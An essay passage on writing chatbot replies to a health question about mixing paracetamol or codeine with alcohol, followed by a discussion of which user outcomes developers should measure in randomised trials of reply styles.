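| "After one or two drinks, a normal dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen) is usually safe for most adults." | It answers the question first. "Usually" is a real hedge, because the NHS accepts a small amount of alcohol with paracetamol while Ireland's HSE advises against any. |
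| "Don't take codeine or any other opioid tonight, because with alcohol it can affect your breathing and kill you." | This is the most serious danger, so it comes early and has a sentence to itself. The reason is short and specific. |
| "Check the packet, as some headache tablets contain both paracetamol and codeine." | She can do this immediately, and it may reveal a danger that she didn't know about. |
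| "If you've had a lot to drink, drink heavily most days or have liver problems, ask a pharmacist or medical helpline before taking paracetamol." | The caveat applies only to some people, and they can tell whether they are among them. A helpline may be open when the pharmacy isn't. |
| "If you tell me which painkiller you have and how much you've drunk, I can be more specific." | It names the missing facts without suggesting that she was wrong to drink or to ask. It also covers ibuprofen without another paragraph. |

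The reply leaves out an apology, a reminder that the chatbot isn't a doctor and advice about drinking less, because those would make the codeine warning easier to miss. It also leaves out "the choice is yours", because reminding people that they're free to choose can backfire when a message is already polite.

Nobody has tested this wording, and a developer should have a pharmacist check it. An Irish health service might reasonably want a more cautious first sentence. She also has to judge for herself what counts as "a lot", which is hard after several drinks. Mentioning paracetamol only after asking how much she has drunk would be safer in that respect, but some people would leave before answering and never see the codeine warning.

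### What developers should measure

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. Such tests can identify replies that break a company's written policy. Developers also need to measure what people do after reading a reply that follows the policy, because these tests can't show that.

| Outcome | What to record | What would mislead |
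|---|---|---|
| Checking | How often people check wrong answers and, separately, right ones | Total checking, which can rise even if people check only the right answers |
| Task outcome | What people finally did, and whether an expert considers it safe | How satisfied they were when the conversation ended |
| Later heeding of warnings | Whether people act on an accurate warning after weeks of using the system | Whether they remember seeing the warning |
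| Departure to other sources | Where people went, and whether the advice there was better or worse | How many stopped typing, since some had what they needed |

A developer should randomly assign users to different reply styles and follow up with every user, including those who leave. Otherwise, a style that drives away annoyed users could look good because only the contented ones remain. The follow-up can be a short questionnaire the next day, along with browsing data from users who agree to share it.

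Some of this research is affordable. About 1,000 people in each group would usually be enough to show that selective caveats had increased the share of people who heed an accurate warning from 10% to 14%. Participants shouldn't be put at risk of mixing codeine and wine, so the test warning could concern a less harmful mistake, such as one that costs them part of a bonus payment. The result would then be less certain to apply to medicines, where people have more to lose and might pay more attention.

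The measures can also conflict. Suppose more people keep using the chatbot when it doesn't disclose its omissions than when it does, but more of those people take the wrong tablet. A company that tracked only how many people left would choose not to disclose omissions, so companies should decide before the trial to give the task outcome more weight.
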